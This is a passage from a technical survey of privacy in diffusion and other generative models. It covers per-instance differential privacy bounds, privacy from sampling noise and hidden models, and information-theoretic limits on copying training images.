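This depends on m and s the same way publishing real records does. They also prove that for one sample, with ε of order 1/s, δ cannot shrink faster than 1/s. They conclude that a meaningful guarantee requires a technique such as DP-SGD.

Even the weak guarantee requires the GAN's errors to be smaller than 1/s, which Lin and colleagues assume. One of these errors shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of random draws from the training set, so getting it below 1/s takes more than s² draws, or over a trillion for a million records.

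Their second result bounds how well an attacker who can generate unlimited samples can infer membership. Let r be the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the population, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outcomes. The attacker's AUC is then at most 1/2 + r − r²/2, or 59.5% when r is 0.1. For GANs, their bound on the excess over 50% shrinks like s^(−1/4), where s is the number of training records, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records. The proof assumes a particular formula for the probability that training ends at each setting of the weights. Lin and colleagues think this formula is unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

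### A guarantee for one record in one dataset

Differential privacy covers the worst possible dataset and record, so its ε can greatly overstate the risk to a particular person. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) proposed a definition for a specific dataset and record. Let X be a dataset, v a record in it, and X′ the same dataset without v. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-per-instance differential privacy for X and v if the differential privacy inequality holds for X and X′, in either order and for every set of outputs. Requiring this for every X and v gives ordinary differential privacy.

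Wang notes that a procedure with an ε of 10 in the worst case might have an ε of 0.1 on a particular dataset. In linear regression, for example, a record has less privacy if it is unusual and the other records predict it badly. The definition is a tool for analysis and does not replace differential privacy. If an owner reduced the noise because one dataset looked safe, the amount of noise would reveal something about that dataset.

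### Wei and colleagues' bound for discrete diffusion models

Wei, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models*, apply this definition to diffusion models for tables of categories, such as sex, diagnosis and age band. The forward process in these models overwrites entries instead of adding Gaussian noise. At step t, each entry keeps its value with probability αₜ and otherwise receives a category drawn uniformly from all k. Let ᾱₜ be the product of these probabilities up to step t. After t steps, an entry is more likely to have its original value than any particular other value, by a factor of

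Rₜ = (1 + (k − 1) · ᾱₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Rₜ is very large when there is little noise and close to 1 when almost nothing of the original remains. The denoiser takes a noisy row and predicts the probability of each possible original value in each column.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the models trained with and without v. First, the denoiser must be well trained, meaning that for every possible noisy row and every column, its predictions are within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γₜ from the exact probabilities determined by the training set. Second, the forward and reverse paths must match, meaning that at each step, the distribution of partly generated rows is within a total variation distance of γ̃ₜ from the distribution of noised training rows.

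Suppose that the table has d columns and the owner releases m samples. In slightly simplified form, Wei and colleagues prove that per-instance differential privacy holds with

δ ≤ m · [ Σₜ ( min(4Nₜ/s, 1) · Dₜ + d/s² ) + error ] / (ε(1 − e^(−ε)))

The sum runs over all denoising steps up to the release. The factor m and the denominator come from the same calculation as for GANs. The error depends on √γₜ and γ̃ₜ and is zero if both assumptions hold exactly.

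Dₜ limits how much one denoising step can differ between the two models. The worst case occurs when the noisy row happens to equal v, and its size depends on how many similar records the table contains. Wei and colleagues measure this as

Simₜ(v) = Σ Rₜ^(−number of columns in which u and v differ)

where the sum runs over all other records u. An exact copy of v counts as 1, and other records count for less the more they differ from v.

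In a table with ten columns and five categories in each, Rₜ is 6 when ᾱₜ is 0.5, so 30,000 records that share no value with v count together as only 0.0005 of a copy of v. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, Rₜ is about 1.05, and the same records count as about 18,000 copies. Heavy noise therefore hides v among records that have nothing in common with it. When the noisy row equals v, the ideal denoiser gives v a weight of exactly 1/(1 + Simₜ(v)), so a record with few similar ones dominates the prediction.

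Nₜ is the number of records that differ from v in no more than a threshold number of columns, and the theorem has a separate threshold for each step. The ratio 4Nₜ/s is an upper bound on the probability that generation passes through the region around v, where the two models differ most.

### How leakage grows during generation

At the start of generation, every record is effectively close to v, so nearly all samples pass through the region where v affects the predicted probabilities. But v is one of s records, so it changes those probabilities by only about one part in s. The divergence between two similar distributions scales with the square of their difference, so Dₜ is of order 1/s².

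Near the end, few samples are close to v, but whether v was in the training set makes a large difference to those that are. The table shows how the two factors combine.

| Stage of generation | Chance of being near v | Dₜ | Contribution to δ for m samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure noise | close to 1 | order 1/s² | order m/s² |
| Nearly finished sample | order 1/s | constant | order m/s |

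The last few steps therefore account for most of the bound. An owner could stop earlier and publish partly noisy rows, with a δ of order m/s², but many entries in those rows would be random. Adding noise faster in the forward process also lowers the bound, because it brings Rₜ closer to 1 and raises the similarity. Wei and colleagues computed the bound for a linear and a sigmoid noise schedule, and it fell as they sped up either one.

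### A lower bound on leakage

The final rate of m/s might come from a loose proof, so Wei and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which δ cannot be much smaller. It has two binary columns, with s − 1 copies of the row (0, 0) and two copies of (1, 1). They compared perfectly trained models with and without one of the (1, 1) rows, using ten diffusion steps. For a single released sample and an ε of 0.04, δ must be at least 1/(6s).

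The proof compares how often the two models generate (1, 1). Both probabilities are of order 1/s, and so is the difference between them. An ε of 0.04 allows for a difference of only about 4% of the smaller probability. The actual difference is larger, so δ must be at least as large as the remainder.

The example proves that no analysis can give these models a rate better than 1/s on every dataset when ε is small. It does not prove that every dataset leaks this much. It also cannot be extended to large ε. A sampler that copied training rows at random would output (1, 1) with probability about 2/s before the removal and 1/s after it, and once ε reaches about 0.7, the factor e^ε is about 2 and accounts for the whole difference.

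If a record has no copies, a model that only reproduces its training records never generates that record once it is removed from the training set, as with the dataset of −1 and +1. So δ must be at least about 1/s, however large ε is.

### Experiments on scaling and removing exposed records

Wei and colleagues checked the scaling by computing the main part of the bound, without the error, for one fixed record. They increased the dataset from 10,000 to 10 million records, none of which shared any value with the fixed record. The result fell as 1/s near the end of generation and approximately as 1/s² halfway through the 100 steps. This confirms how the formula behaves but does not measure how much a trained model leaks.

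They also give an algorithm that computes the main part of the bound for every record in a tabular dataset, so that the owner can find the most exposed records. They applied it to three public datasets, removed the records with the highest values, trained a diffusion model on the rest and generated synthetic rows. The table shows how accurate a classifier trained on the synthetic rows is on real data, before and after the largest removal.

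| Dataset | Records | Columns | Largest share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 30,718 | 9 | 50% | 81% → 78% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 73% → 70% |
| Loan | 480 | 11 | 5% | 81.1% → 79.8% |

Removing 3% of Adult or 1% of German Credit improved accuracy, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the removal of outliers that were of little use for training the classifier. The average and highest bounds fell at first, partly because the removed records were the ones with the highest bounds. As more records were removed, the bounds stopped falling and sometimes fluctuated. Each remaining record is less well hidden in a smaller dataset, and some records may become outliers once their neighbours are gone.

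Removing records also creates a privacy problem that the bound does not account for. The theorem compares two fixed training sets, but the choice of records to remove depends on the data, so one person's presence can affect whether the owner removes somebody else's record.

Only one of their experiments measured leakage from actual samples. They trained models on 20% of the Adult records and then trained a classifier on the generated rows. The attack labelled real records as members if this classifier predicted them most confidently. With the slowest noising, it was right for 28% to 29% of the records it labelled, compared with 20% for guessing. Faster noising reduced this to about 22%, as the theory predicts. These figures are averages for a simple attack, so outliers could be much more exposed.

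### Why the per-record scores must stay secret

Wang warns against telling people their own privacy scores because each score also depends on everybody else's data. In Wei and colleagues' bound, a low score means that the dataset contains many records like one's own. A patient with an unusual combination of diagnoses who received a low score would therefore learn that many other patients in the dataset have similar records.

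Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show that a single score can undo the protection completely. Suppose that a hospital publishes the number of patients with some condition after adding Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². The true count is 120 and the published figure is 123.3. An attacker who has the condition, but knows that her record is not in the data, learns her privacy loss L for this output. Including her would raise the count by one, so the formula for L gives

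true count = 123.3 − 0.5 ± σ² · L

In this case σ² · L is 2.8, so the count must be 120 or 125.6. Only 120 is a whole number, so the noise has not hidden the count.

Redberg and Wang propose instead releasing a noisy function that people can use to compute a bound on their own privacy loss. Their method applies to simpler models with a convex training loss, such as logistic regression, but not to diffusion models. An owner who uses Wei and colleagues' algorithm therefore has to keep the results confidential, as they advise.

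### Where the bound stops being informative

The theorem's error term has no factor of 1/s, so a larger dataset does not reduce it. The proof also multiplies √γₜ by a factor that grows as the noise falls. With five categories and ᾱₜ at 0.99, this factor exceeds 3,000 for each column. For the Adult data, keeping this part of the error below 1/s would require a γₜ of about 10⁻¹⁶. The denoiser's probabilities would then have to be correct to about eight decimal places, even for noisy rows that never occur in training. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks is not that precise.

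The assumption that the paths match is even more restrictive. Near the end of generation, the noised training rows are training rows with a few entries changed. A model whose distribution is within 1/s of theirs generates any other kind of row less than once in s samples. Such a model is close to copying its training data at random, so the theorem unsurprisingly gives it the same δ as the hospital's scheme. A model that generalizes may leak much less, but its error is too large for the theorem to show this. The algorithm leaves out the error, so its scores are useful for ranking records but do not guarantee privacy.

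The privacy guarantee also weakens as more samples are released. Since δ is of order m/s, it exceeds the 1/s threshold by a factor of about m, whatever the size of the dataset. Synthetic datasets are often as large as the originals, and in their removal experiments Wei and colleagues generated as many rows in each class as the original data had. When m equals s, δ is of order 1, and a δ of 1 allows any leak. For example, if a model that copies training records at random releases s samples, a given record has a 63% chance of appearing among them.

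A larger ε does not solve this, because for large ε the bound falls only in proportion to 1/ε. Reducing δ from about 1 to 1/(100 × s) would take an ε of about 100 × s, or 3 million for the Adult data. Even stopping at a noisy step, where δ is of order m/s², only reduces δ to about 1/s when m equals s.

### Whether the result carries over to images

Wei and colleagues expect the core of their argument to extend to images, but several steps of the proof depend on the data having a finite number of categories. The rate could not be much better for a perfectly trained image model. It only returns training images, so the limit for a record with no copies applies to it too.

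Real image networks differ from the ideal denoiser, and Dodson and colleagues found that the difference is particularly large at very low noise. Wei and colleagues' theorem places most of the leakage at these noise levels, so its account of when leakage occurs may not hold for real networks.

Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, describe their work as a continuous-data counterpart to that of Wei and colleagues. However, their guarantee applies to a modified ideal denoiser that limits each training image's contribution. Nobody has found a practical way to calculate how much a trained network's predictions could change if one image were removed from its training data. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee for samplers that use such a network at every step remains an open problem.

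## Privacy from sampling noise and from keeping the model hidden

The standard diffusion sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at nearly every step. Adding Gaussian noise to a result is also a common way to achieve differential privacy, so the sampler's noise might hide individual records without changing training. Cheng and colleagues calculated how much privacy this noise can provide, but they had to replace the trained network to do so. An owner may also gain some privacy by training a model with differential privacy and keeping it secret, so that outsiders see only samples made from random inputs they don't know.

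### Gaussian differential privacy

Suppose the owner of a dataset wants to publish a list of numbers computed from it. The sensitivity of the computation is the greatest distance that adding or removing one record can move the result. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise to each number. If the sensitivity is Δ and the noise has standard deviation τ, one record shifts the result by at most Δ/τ standard deviations, so the release satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = Δ/τ.

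This form of the guarantee makes it easy to add up several releases. Each release has its own noise, so the shifts a record causes act like the sides of a right-angled box, and the total shift is the diagonal:

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

A hundred releases with a μ of 0.1 each have a total μ of 1. The rule holds even when each release depends on the earlier ones. The total converts into the usual parameters through

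δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With δ at 0.00001, a μ of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4.

### Bounding the influence of one record

In the convention x = y + σz, a denoising step that lowers the noise level from σ to σ − h computes

x′ = (1 − 2h/σ) · x + (2h/σ) · D(x; σ) + √(2hσ) · z

Only the denoiser D depends on the training data, and the last term is noise that the sampler adds anyway. The step would be a Gaussian mechanism if D had a known sensitivity, but a trained network has no known sensitivity.

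To obtain a bound, Cheng and colleagues considered limiting how steeply the network's output can change with its input. But this barely constrains how the output changes with the training set, and the resulting bound is about as large as the whole range of possible images.

Sehwag, Panda and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Generation of High Fidelity Samples From Diffusion Models*, get around the problem by training an ensemble of ordinary diffusion models and combining their predictions. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, each of k models learns from a separate part of the data, so one record affects only one of the k clipped predictions. The guarantee covers real trained networks, but it applies to one sample at a time, and each network has less data to learn from.

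Cheng and colleagues instead start from the ideal denoiser, which needs no training. Let pᵢ be the Gaussian density of the noisy input x around training record yᵢ. The ideal denoiser is the average of the products pᵢyᵢ, divided by the average of the densities pᵢ. They change it in two ways:

- They shorten any product pᵢyᵢ that is longer than a fixed length C to length C.
- They replace the divisor, which depends on the private data, with a fixed public number β.

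With n training records, adding or removing one now moves the average by at most 2C/n. The record's own term accounts for C/n, and the change in the number of records being averaged accounts for up to another C/n. The denoising step multiplies this movement by 2h/(σβ) and adds noise of size √(2hσ), so the step satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

μ = (2C/(βn)) · √(2h/σ³)

For example, with C = 1, β = 1 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a step from σ = 0.1 to 0.09 has a μ of 0.00004 × √20, or about 0.00018.

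### Why the last steps cost the most

As the noise level σ falls, the sampler adds less noise at each step, and the same record becomes easier to detect. With the step sizes that Cheng and colleagues use, μ grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ. If the steps are small, the sum of their squares approaches an integral, and the total for one sample is approximately

μ ≈ 2C/(βn · σ_end)

where σ_end is the noise level at which the sampler stops. In the example, stopping at 0.1 gives a total of 0.0004. The steps from σ = 80 down to 1 contribute only 1% of the sum of squares, while the steps from 1 to 0.1 contribute the other 99%.

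Each additional output adds the same sum of squares, so N outputs multiply μ by √N. Releasing 50,000 samples would raise the total μ to about 0.09, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.3.

Cheng and colleagues report far worse results for CIFAR-10. Generating a single sample gives an ε of about 200 if the sampler stops at σ = 0.1, the level needed for a recognizable image. Stopping at σ = 5 lowers ε to about 1, but the sample then looks like pure noise. An ε of 200 corresponds to a μ of about 16, which by the formula requires a C of about 40,000.

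C has to be large because one training record usually dominates the ideal denoiser's weighted average near the end of sampling. After clipping, that record can contribute a vector of length at most C/(βn), whereas a typical CIFAR-10 image is a vector of length about 28. A sampler that draws a complete image from one record therefore needs C/(βn) to be about 28, and the factor of 1/n no longer provides any protection. A private version of this denoiser can only produce blends of many records.

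### Using a few images for each output

Cheng and colleagues reduce the privacy loss by using only B randomly drawn private images for each output, so the other images have no influence on it. With B = 25 and 50,000 outputs, each CIFAR-10 image affects 25 outputs on average.

The sampler uses the same B images for all the private steps of an output, because drawing new ones at every step would pull the sample toward different pictures and its content would never settle. Each drawn image therefore influences the whole sequence of steps, so the privacy calculation must first combine the steps, with B in place of n, and can apply the benefit of random selection only once per output.

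The square-root rule no longer gives the exact total, because an attacker doesn't know which outputs used the record. Cheng and colleagues compute ε numerically and always round towards a larger ε, so the result is an upper bound. The usual normal approximation is unreliable here. In one setting it gave an ε of 4.3 where the upper bound was 6.3, and in another it gave 25,905 where the upper bound was 108.

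### Handing over to a public model

Since the low-noise steps add the most to ε, Cheng and colleagues leave them to a diffusion model trained on public data. The private steps stop partway through generation. The sampler then adds noise to return the sample to a slightly higher noise level, and the public model finishes it. The added noise lets the public model repair flaws left by the private steps. These later steps don't use the private images, so they add nothing to ε.

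The public model used for CIFAR-10 was trained on ImageNet, and the one used for CelebA was trained on FFHQ faces. The table shows results for 50,000 released samples with B = 25 and added noise that moves the sample back three steps. δ is 0.00001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.000001 for CelebA.

| Share of steps that use private images | ε, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | ε, CelebA | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
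| 55% | 0.3 | 45.7 | 0.1 | 35.2 |
| 62% | 1.7 | 29.7 | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| 65% | 6.3 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
| 67% | 25.7 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 17.9 |
| 70% | 108.4 | 16.4 | 53.0 | 14.7 |

A small extension of the private steps greatly weakens the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, extending them from 65% to 70% lowers the FID from 25.0 to 16.4 but raises ε from 6 to 108.

The bound is at least robust to a stricter δ. Using another accounting method, Cheng and colleagues found that reducing δ from 0.00001 to 1/n² raised ε from 7.8 to 12.9 at the 65% setting. The order m/s bound for ordinary samples breaks down at such values.

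Other private methods produce better images. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues list an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10 for a privately trained latent diffusion model and 7.9 at ε = 0.67 for Private Evolution.

Much of the quality may also come from the public model. When the added noise moved CIFAR-10 samples back by nine steps instead of three, the FID stayed between 29 and 31 at every setting in the table's first column, even though ε ranged from 0.3 to 108. In that case, the private images made almost no difference to the measured quality.

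### Gaps between the formula and the experiments

In the formula, μ is proportional to C/B for private steps that use a batch of B images, so with a fixed C, a larger batch should hide each image better. At the 65% setting, increasing the batch from 25 to 200 images should lower ε on CIFAR-10 from 6.3 to about 1, but Cheng and colleagues report a rise to 49.6. Their values match the formula only if C grows in proportion to B, which would keep each image's influence on the average the same as the batch grows.

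The weights raise a more serious question, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the Gaussian density pᵢ is extremely small in that many dimensions unless there is very little noise. At σ = 0.5, it is at most about 10⁻³⁰⁰, even if the noisy input exactly matches a training image. With β = 1, the private images would have no detectable effect at this noise level or any higher one, which includes every private step at the 65% setting.

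Yet changing β from 1 to 2 raised the samples' FID from 27.1 to 62.8 at the 65% setting with 50 images per output. The program must therefore scale the weights in some other way. If that scale depends on the private images, as it does in the ordinary ideal denoiser, the sensitivity bound of 2C/B does not cover it, and the guarantee needs a new proof.

### Whether the substitute behaves like a trained network

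Even a correct proof would apply only to the clipped denoiser, not to a network trained on the private data. Cheng and colleagues argue that, in the early and middle steps, the ideal denoiser is similar enough to a trained network to show where leakage occurs.

Their first piece of evidence is the angle between the directions in which the two denoisers move a sample. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of this angle is at least 0.99 for noise levels down to σ = 3.3, and 0.98 at σ = 0.55. At high noise levels, however, this agreement is almost automatic, because each direction is the same noisy input minus a predicted image. At σ = 10, the noise has a length of about 550, about 20 times that of a typical image, so two denoisers that predicted unrelated images would still have a cosine above 0.99.

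Swapping the denoisers is a more informative test. Cheng and colleagues generated 2,048 images with a network, then generated them again from the same noise, replacing the network with the ideal denoiser for six consecutive steps. For comparison, they used the network for every step but redrew the random noise in those six. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the new images the same labels as the originals.

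| Noise levels of the six steps | Same label after swapping denoisers | Same label after redrawing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 7.5 | 87% | 41% |
| 6.1 to 2.0 | 46% | 39% |
| 1.5 to 0.4 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.14 to 0.02 | 15% | 79% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the ideal denoiser is a reasonable substitute down to about σ = 2, because swapping denoisers changes the image less than redrawing the noise does. That is a low standard for the second row, where the swap changed the label of more than half the images. The private steps at the 65% setting also continue well into the range of the third row, where Cheng and colleagues accept that the comparison is weaker.

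In independent work, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, compared the ideal denoiser with four CIFAR-10 networks on noisy versions of training images. The networks matched it closely at high and low noise but differed substantially at medium noise, between σ = 0.3 and 10, with the largest error near 3. All four made similar errors despite their different architectures. Niedoba and colleagues reproduced much of this behaviour by applying the ideal denoiser to small patches and averaging the results where the patches overlap.

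Networks can generate new images because of these errors. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) reports a similar pattern for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, where new images arise because the network fails to match the exact solution, mainly early in generation. It is therefore a poor assumption that the network behaves like the exact solution in the early and middle steps, which Cheng and colleagues assign to the private denoiser.

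The two may also leak at different stages. In Cheng and colleagues' calculation, the low-noise steps add the most privacy loss because the sampler adds little noise there. But when Dodson and colleagues swapped trained networks at low noise, the rate of copying hardly changed.

Cheng and colleagues also ran SecMI, Duan and colleagues' membership attack, against a CIFAR-10 network at several stages of generation. The attack was never more than 51% accurate. This is weak evidence about how much the network leaks, since the same attack reached 81% in its original CIFAR-10 tests.

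The clipped denoiser could still be useful for generating private training data. Cheng and colleagues suggest sampling from it and training an ordinary network only on those samples and public data. That network would have the same privacy guarantee as the samples without DP-SGD, if the guarantee is sound.

### When an attacker can choose the input

Samples from a model trained with differential privacy are at least as private as the model's weights. The samples might be more private, because a few of them reveal only part of what the weights contain. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility in linear regression, where a model is a table of weights that multiplies its input.

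Suppose the owner of a model with d weights and a single output fits the weights and then adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to each one. If changing one training record moves the fitted weights by a distance of at most Δ, releasing the noisy weights satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = Δ/τ.

Now suppose the owner keeps the weights secret but lets an attacker choose an input and see the output. Differential privacy assumes the attacker knows both candidate datasets, and therefore the direction in which the weights would move. The attacker submits an input of length 1 that points in this direction. Changing the record then shifts the output by the full distance Δ, while the noise in the output still has standard deviation τ. The ratio is again Δ/τ, so one output leaks as much as all d weights.

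A model with several outputs can leak less for a particular pair of datasets, but Pierquin and colleagues prove that the worst case is no better. They find the same for models trained to convergence with noisy gradient descent, a simpler relative of DP-SGD. For any two datasets that differ in one label, the attacker can find an input whose output leaks as much as the weights.

For a diffusion model, the corresponding input is the noise that generation starts from. Lian and colleagues' membership attack on fine-tuned Stable Diffusion relied on choosing this noise.

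### When the inputs are random and hidden

The result changes if the owner draws the inputs at random and never reveals them. Suppose that each of the d inputs is a standard normal number. The output is the sum of d products, each a weight times an input, so for large d it is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

dτ² + ‖v‖²

where v is the vector of weights before the owner adds noise. Changing a record no longer shifts the mean of the output. It only alters the variance, which comes mostly from the noise.

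For example, with d = 1,000 and τ = 1, changing one record might increase the length of v from 1 to 2. Releasing the weights would then give μ = 1. The variance of a single random output would rise only from 1,001 to 1,004, which is almost impossible to detect.

Pierquin and colleagues measure the benefit with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the Gaussian mechanism, it is proportional to μ². Under the normal approximation, the divergence for one random output is about 1/(2d) of the divergence for the weights. For l synthetic records of k numbers each, the fraction is at most about

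kl / (2(d − k))

The fraction grows with every record released, so the argument works only when the model has many more inputs than there are synthetic records. The proof's bound on the error of the normal approximation also does not carry over directly to the Rényi divergence. Numerical estimates suggest that the divergence falls like 1/d for a single output, but more slowly, at about 1/√d, for ten outputs.

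### Releasing unlimited samples from a linear generator

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for linear generators, an attacker cannot always reconstruct the model and cancel the privacy benefit of hiding it, even with unlimited samples. These generators produce a record by multiplying d random normal inputs by a weight matrix V.

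Every record from such a generator is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance VᵀV. An attacker with unlimited records can therefore learn VᵀV exactly, but nothing else about V. If each record is a single number, V is a vector of d weights and VᵀV is its squared length, so the attacker learns the vector's length but not its direction.

When a record changes the weights only slightly, the divergence for unlimited samples is at most the following fraction of the divergence for the weights:

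2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

Here R is the length of the weights before the owner adds noise, divided by the noise τ, for whichever of the two datasets gives the larger value. The fraction does not depend on the number of samples or the size of each record. With 100 inputs, it is about 2% when R = 1 and 67% when R = 10.

Long weight vectors lose the benefit because noise at right angles to a long vector hardly changes its length, so the length reveals a shift along the vector about as precisely as the weights themselves would. Pierquin and colleagues prove that the worst case does not improve without a limit on R, which an owner can impose by penalizing large weights in the regression or by clipping them. Their bound for larger changes in the weights is weaker and falls only as 1/√d.

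To look for the same effect outside linear models, they used DP-SGD to train small variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that turn a random code into a record in one pass. The two training sets each had four records of three binary digits and differed in one record. An attacker with 3,000 shadow models used between 10 and 1,000 of a model's synthetic records to try to determine which set the model had been trained on.

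The attack's AUC rose with the number of synthetic records but soon levelled off, at a lower value for models with longer random codes. Both trends agree with the theory. However, a model with a longer code also has more weights, each with its own noise from DP-SGD, so it may have learned less about its training data.

### Why the result does not yet apply to diffusion models

The theorems compare the privacy loss from releasing samples with the loss from releasing weights, so they help only if the weights already have a privacy guarantee. An ordinary diffusion model has no such guarantee, and a fraction of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. The theorems also assume the owner adds noise to the finished weights, whereas private diffusion models usually rely on DP-SGD, which adds noise throughout training.

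The larger obstacle is that a diffusion model can produce a near-exact copy of one training image. A linear generator with normal inputs can produce only Gaussian samples, and even unlimited samples reveal only a covariance matrix, which summarizes the whole dataset. The direction of its weights stays hidden because it has no effect on the samples. A memorized image does affect a diffusion model's samples, and enough samples reveal everything about the model's output distribution, including any such copies.

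Pierquin and colleagues suggest extending their argument to neural networks by replacing a network with its best linear approximation. For a simple two-layer network, they bound the approximation error and find that it is small when the random inputs are small. But their bound uses a distance measure too weak to establish differential privacy. A diffusion sampler also starts from strong noise and depends on the denoiser's nonlinearity to turn that noise into distinct images, so a linear approximation would probably be poor.

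A developer who has trained a diffusion model with DP-SGD may gain some extra protection by releasing only samples and choosing the starting noise in secret. Nobody can yet quantify this extra protection, so the developer can justify claiming only the ε of the trained model.

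## Bounds from information theory and from models that never saw the record

Ordinary diffusion training has no differential privacy guarantee, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that still apply. Some limit how much a sample reveals about the training set on average. Others compare a model's outputs with those of a "safe" model trained without the record in question.

### Mutual information and model information

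Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. For quantities A and B, it is the average of

ln( Pr(A and B) / (Pr(A) · Pr(B)) )

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. If A and B are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. If A is a fair coin toss and B always matches it, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If B matches the toss 60% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.02 nats.

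*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to diffusion models. Suppose a developer draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and generates one sample. Model information is the mutual information between the trained model and the sample. It is zero if every training set leads to the same distribution of outputs, and infinite if each model only copies its own training images, because a single sample then identifies the model among an unlimited number of possible models.

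Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images, but here the denoisers give a way to compute it. Let D be the trained denoiser. Let D̄ be an average of the denoisers from all possible training sets, which weights each one by the probability that its model produced the noisy sample x. In the convention x = y + σz, where y is now a generated sample, the formula of Pai and colleagues becomes

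model information = ∫ (average of ‖D(x; σ) − D̄(x; σ)‖²) / σ³ dσ

The integral runs over all noise levels. Suppose, for example, that training can produce only two models, equally often, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. D is −1 or +1, and D̄ is tanh(x/σ²), the ideal denoiser for a dataset of both numbers. At high noise, D̄ is close to 0 and far from D, but the factor 1/σ³ makes the contribution small. At low noise, x shows which model produced it, so D̄ agrees with D and the contribution vanishes. The levels in between supply the rest of the total, which is ln 2 because which of the two equally likely models produced a clean sample can be identified from the sample.

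Nobody can train a model on every possible training set, so Pai and colleagues trained four models for each setting. They used two to approximate D̄ and compared the other two with that approximation. A poor approximation can only increase the average difference, so apart from numerical error, the method overestimates model information on average. On Fashion-MNIST, using ten models instead of four barely changed the estimates.

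### A limit on copying

Small model information limits how often a model copies its own training set. Choose any rule for deciding whether an output counts as a copy of something in a given training set. If I is the model information, Pai and colleagues prove that

average copying rate ≤ baseline + √(I/2)

The baseline is the rate at which a model trained on a different random training set would produce outputs that the rule counts as copies of items in this training set. The baseline could be high if the rule is loose enough to count any two blue skies as copies.

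If the model information I is 0.02 nats, √(I/2) is 0.10, so copying can exceed the baseline by at most 10 percentage points. A model that copied training images in one out of ten outputs would still satisfy this limit. Because of the square root, I would have to be 0.000002 nats for the bound to limit the excess to one output in a thousand. A second version of the bound, √(1 − e^(−I)), gives 0.14 when I is 0.02 nats, but it never exceeds 1.

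Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An Exact Information Theory of Generalization Phase Transitions in Bayesian Diffusion Models*, give a lower bound on a related quantity, the mutual information between a noisy observation and the identity of the training image it came from. If an observer can always identify which of n training images it was, the mutual information must be at least ln n, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 images. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result about errors in communication. The inequality alone does not prove that copying stops as soon as the information falls below ln n.

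### Measurements on ImageNet

Pai and colleagues measured model information on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained networks of four sizes on training sets of 12 sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images. To avoid infinite values, they stopped the integral at a noise level smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

In the table, the critical size is the approximate number of training images at which the model stops copying, and the next column gives the maximum model information above the floor. Both come from a curve that Pai and colleagues fitted to their measurements. They measured the floor by training several models on the same 1.27 million images.

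| Parameters | Critical size | Maximum (nats) | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 images | 93,683 | 330 |
| 20 million | 511 images | 80,611 | 266 |
| 44 million | 673 images | 72,264 | 226 |
| 83 million | 836 images | 66,303 | 218 |

With very few training images, nearly every output was a copy. The copying rate fell to one half at about a quarter of the critical training set size and to zero just above the critical size. Larger networks needed more images to pass this memorization-generalization transition.

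Beyond the transition, model information above the floor fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of training images. Pai and colleagues derive the same rate for a simple model that learns only the covariance of Gaussian data. The rate follows because models trained on different datasets differ by amounts of order 1/√N, and the information depends on the square of that difference.

The floor comes partly from randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, and partly from error in the estimate. Differences between training sets cannot contribute, because all the models used to estimate the floor had the same training set.

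Even at the floor, the bound on copying is useless. For the largest network, the bound is √(218/2), or about 10, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The floor is only about 0.018 nats for each of the 12,288 pixel values, but the bound depends on their total of 218 nats, which is about 10,000 times the 0.02 nats needed for a bound of 10%.

The copying bound also holds if I counts only the information that a sample carries about the training set, excluding information about randomness in training. From the fitted curve, this part is about 18 nats for the largest network at 100,000 images. That is still far too much for the bound to be useful. If the 1/N decay continued, reaching 0.02 nats would take about 90 million images. The copying test found no copies above the transition, so the bound is very loose for these models.

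Pai and colleagues also used the smaller networks to predict results for the largest one on 250,000 images. The measured model information was within 7% of the prediction, and the model produced no copies, as predicted. But at that size nearly all the model information belongs to the floor, so this agreement mostly shows that the floor is predictable.

### The share of a single record

The total also limits what a sample reveals about individual records, provided that the records are independent. Let S be the generated sample and y₁ to y_N the training records. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into a sum, in which the term for yᵢ is the information that S adds about yᵢ for someone who already knows the records before it. When the records are independent, those earlier records reveal nothing about yᵢ by themselves, so knowing them cannot reduce what S reveals about it.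 Therefore,

I(y₁; S) + … + I(y_N; S) ≤ I(training set; S) ≤ model information

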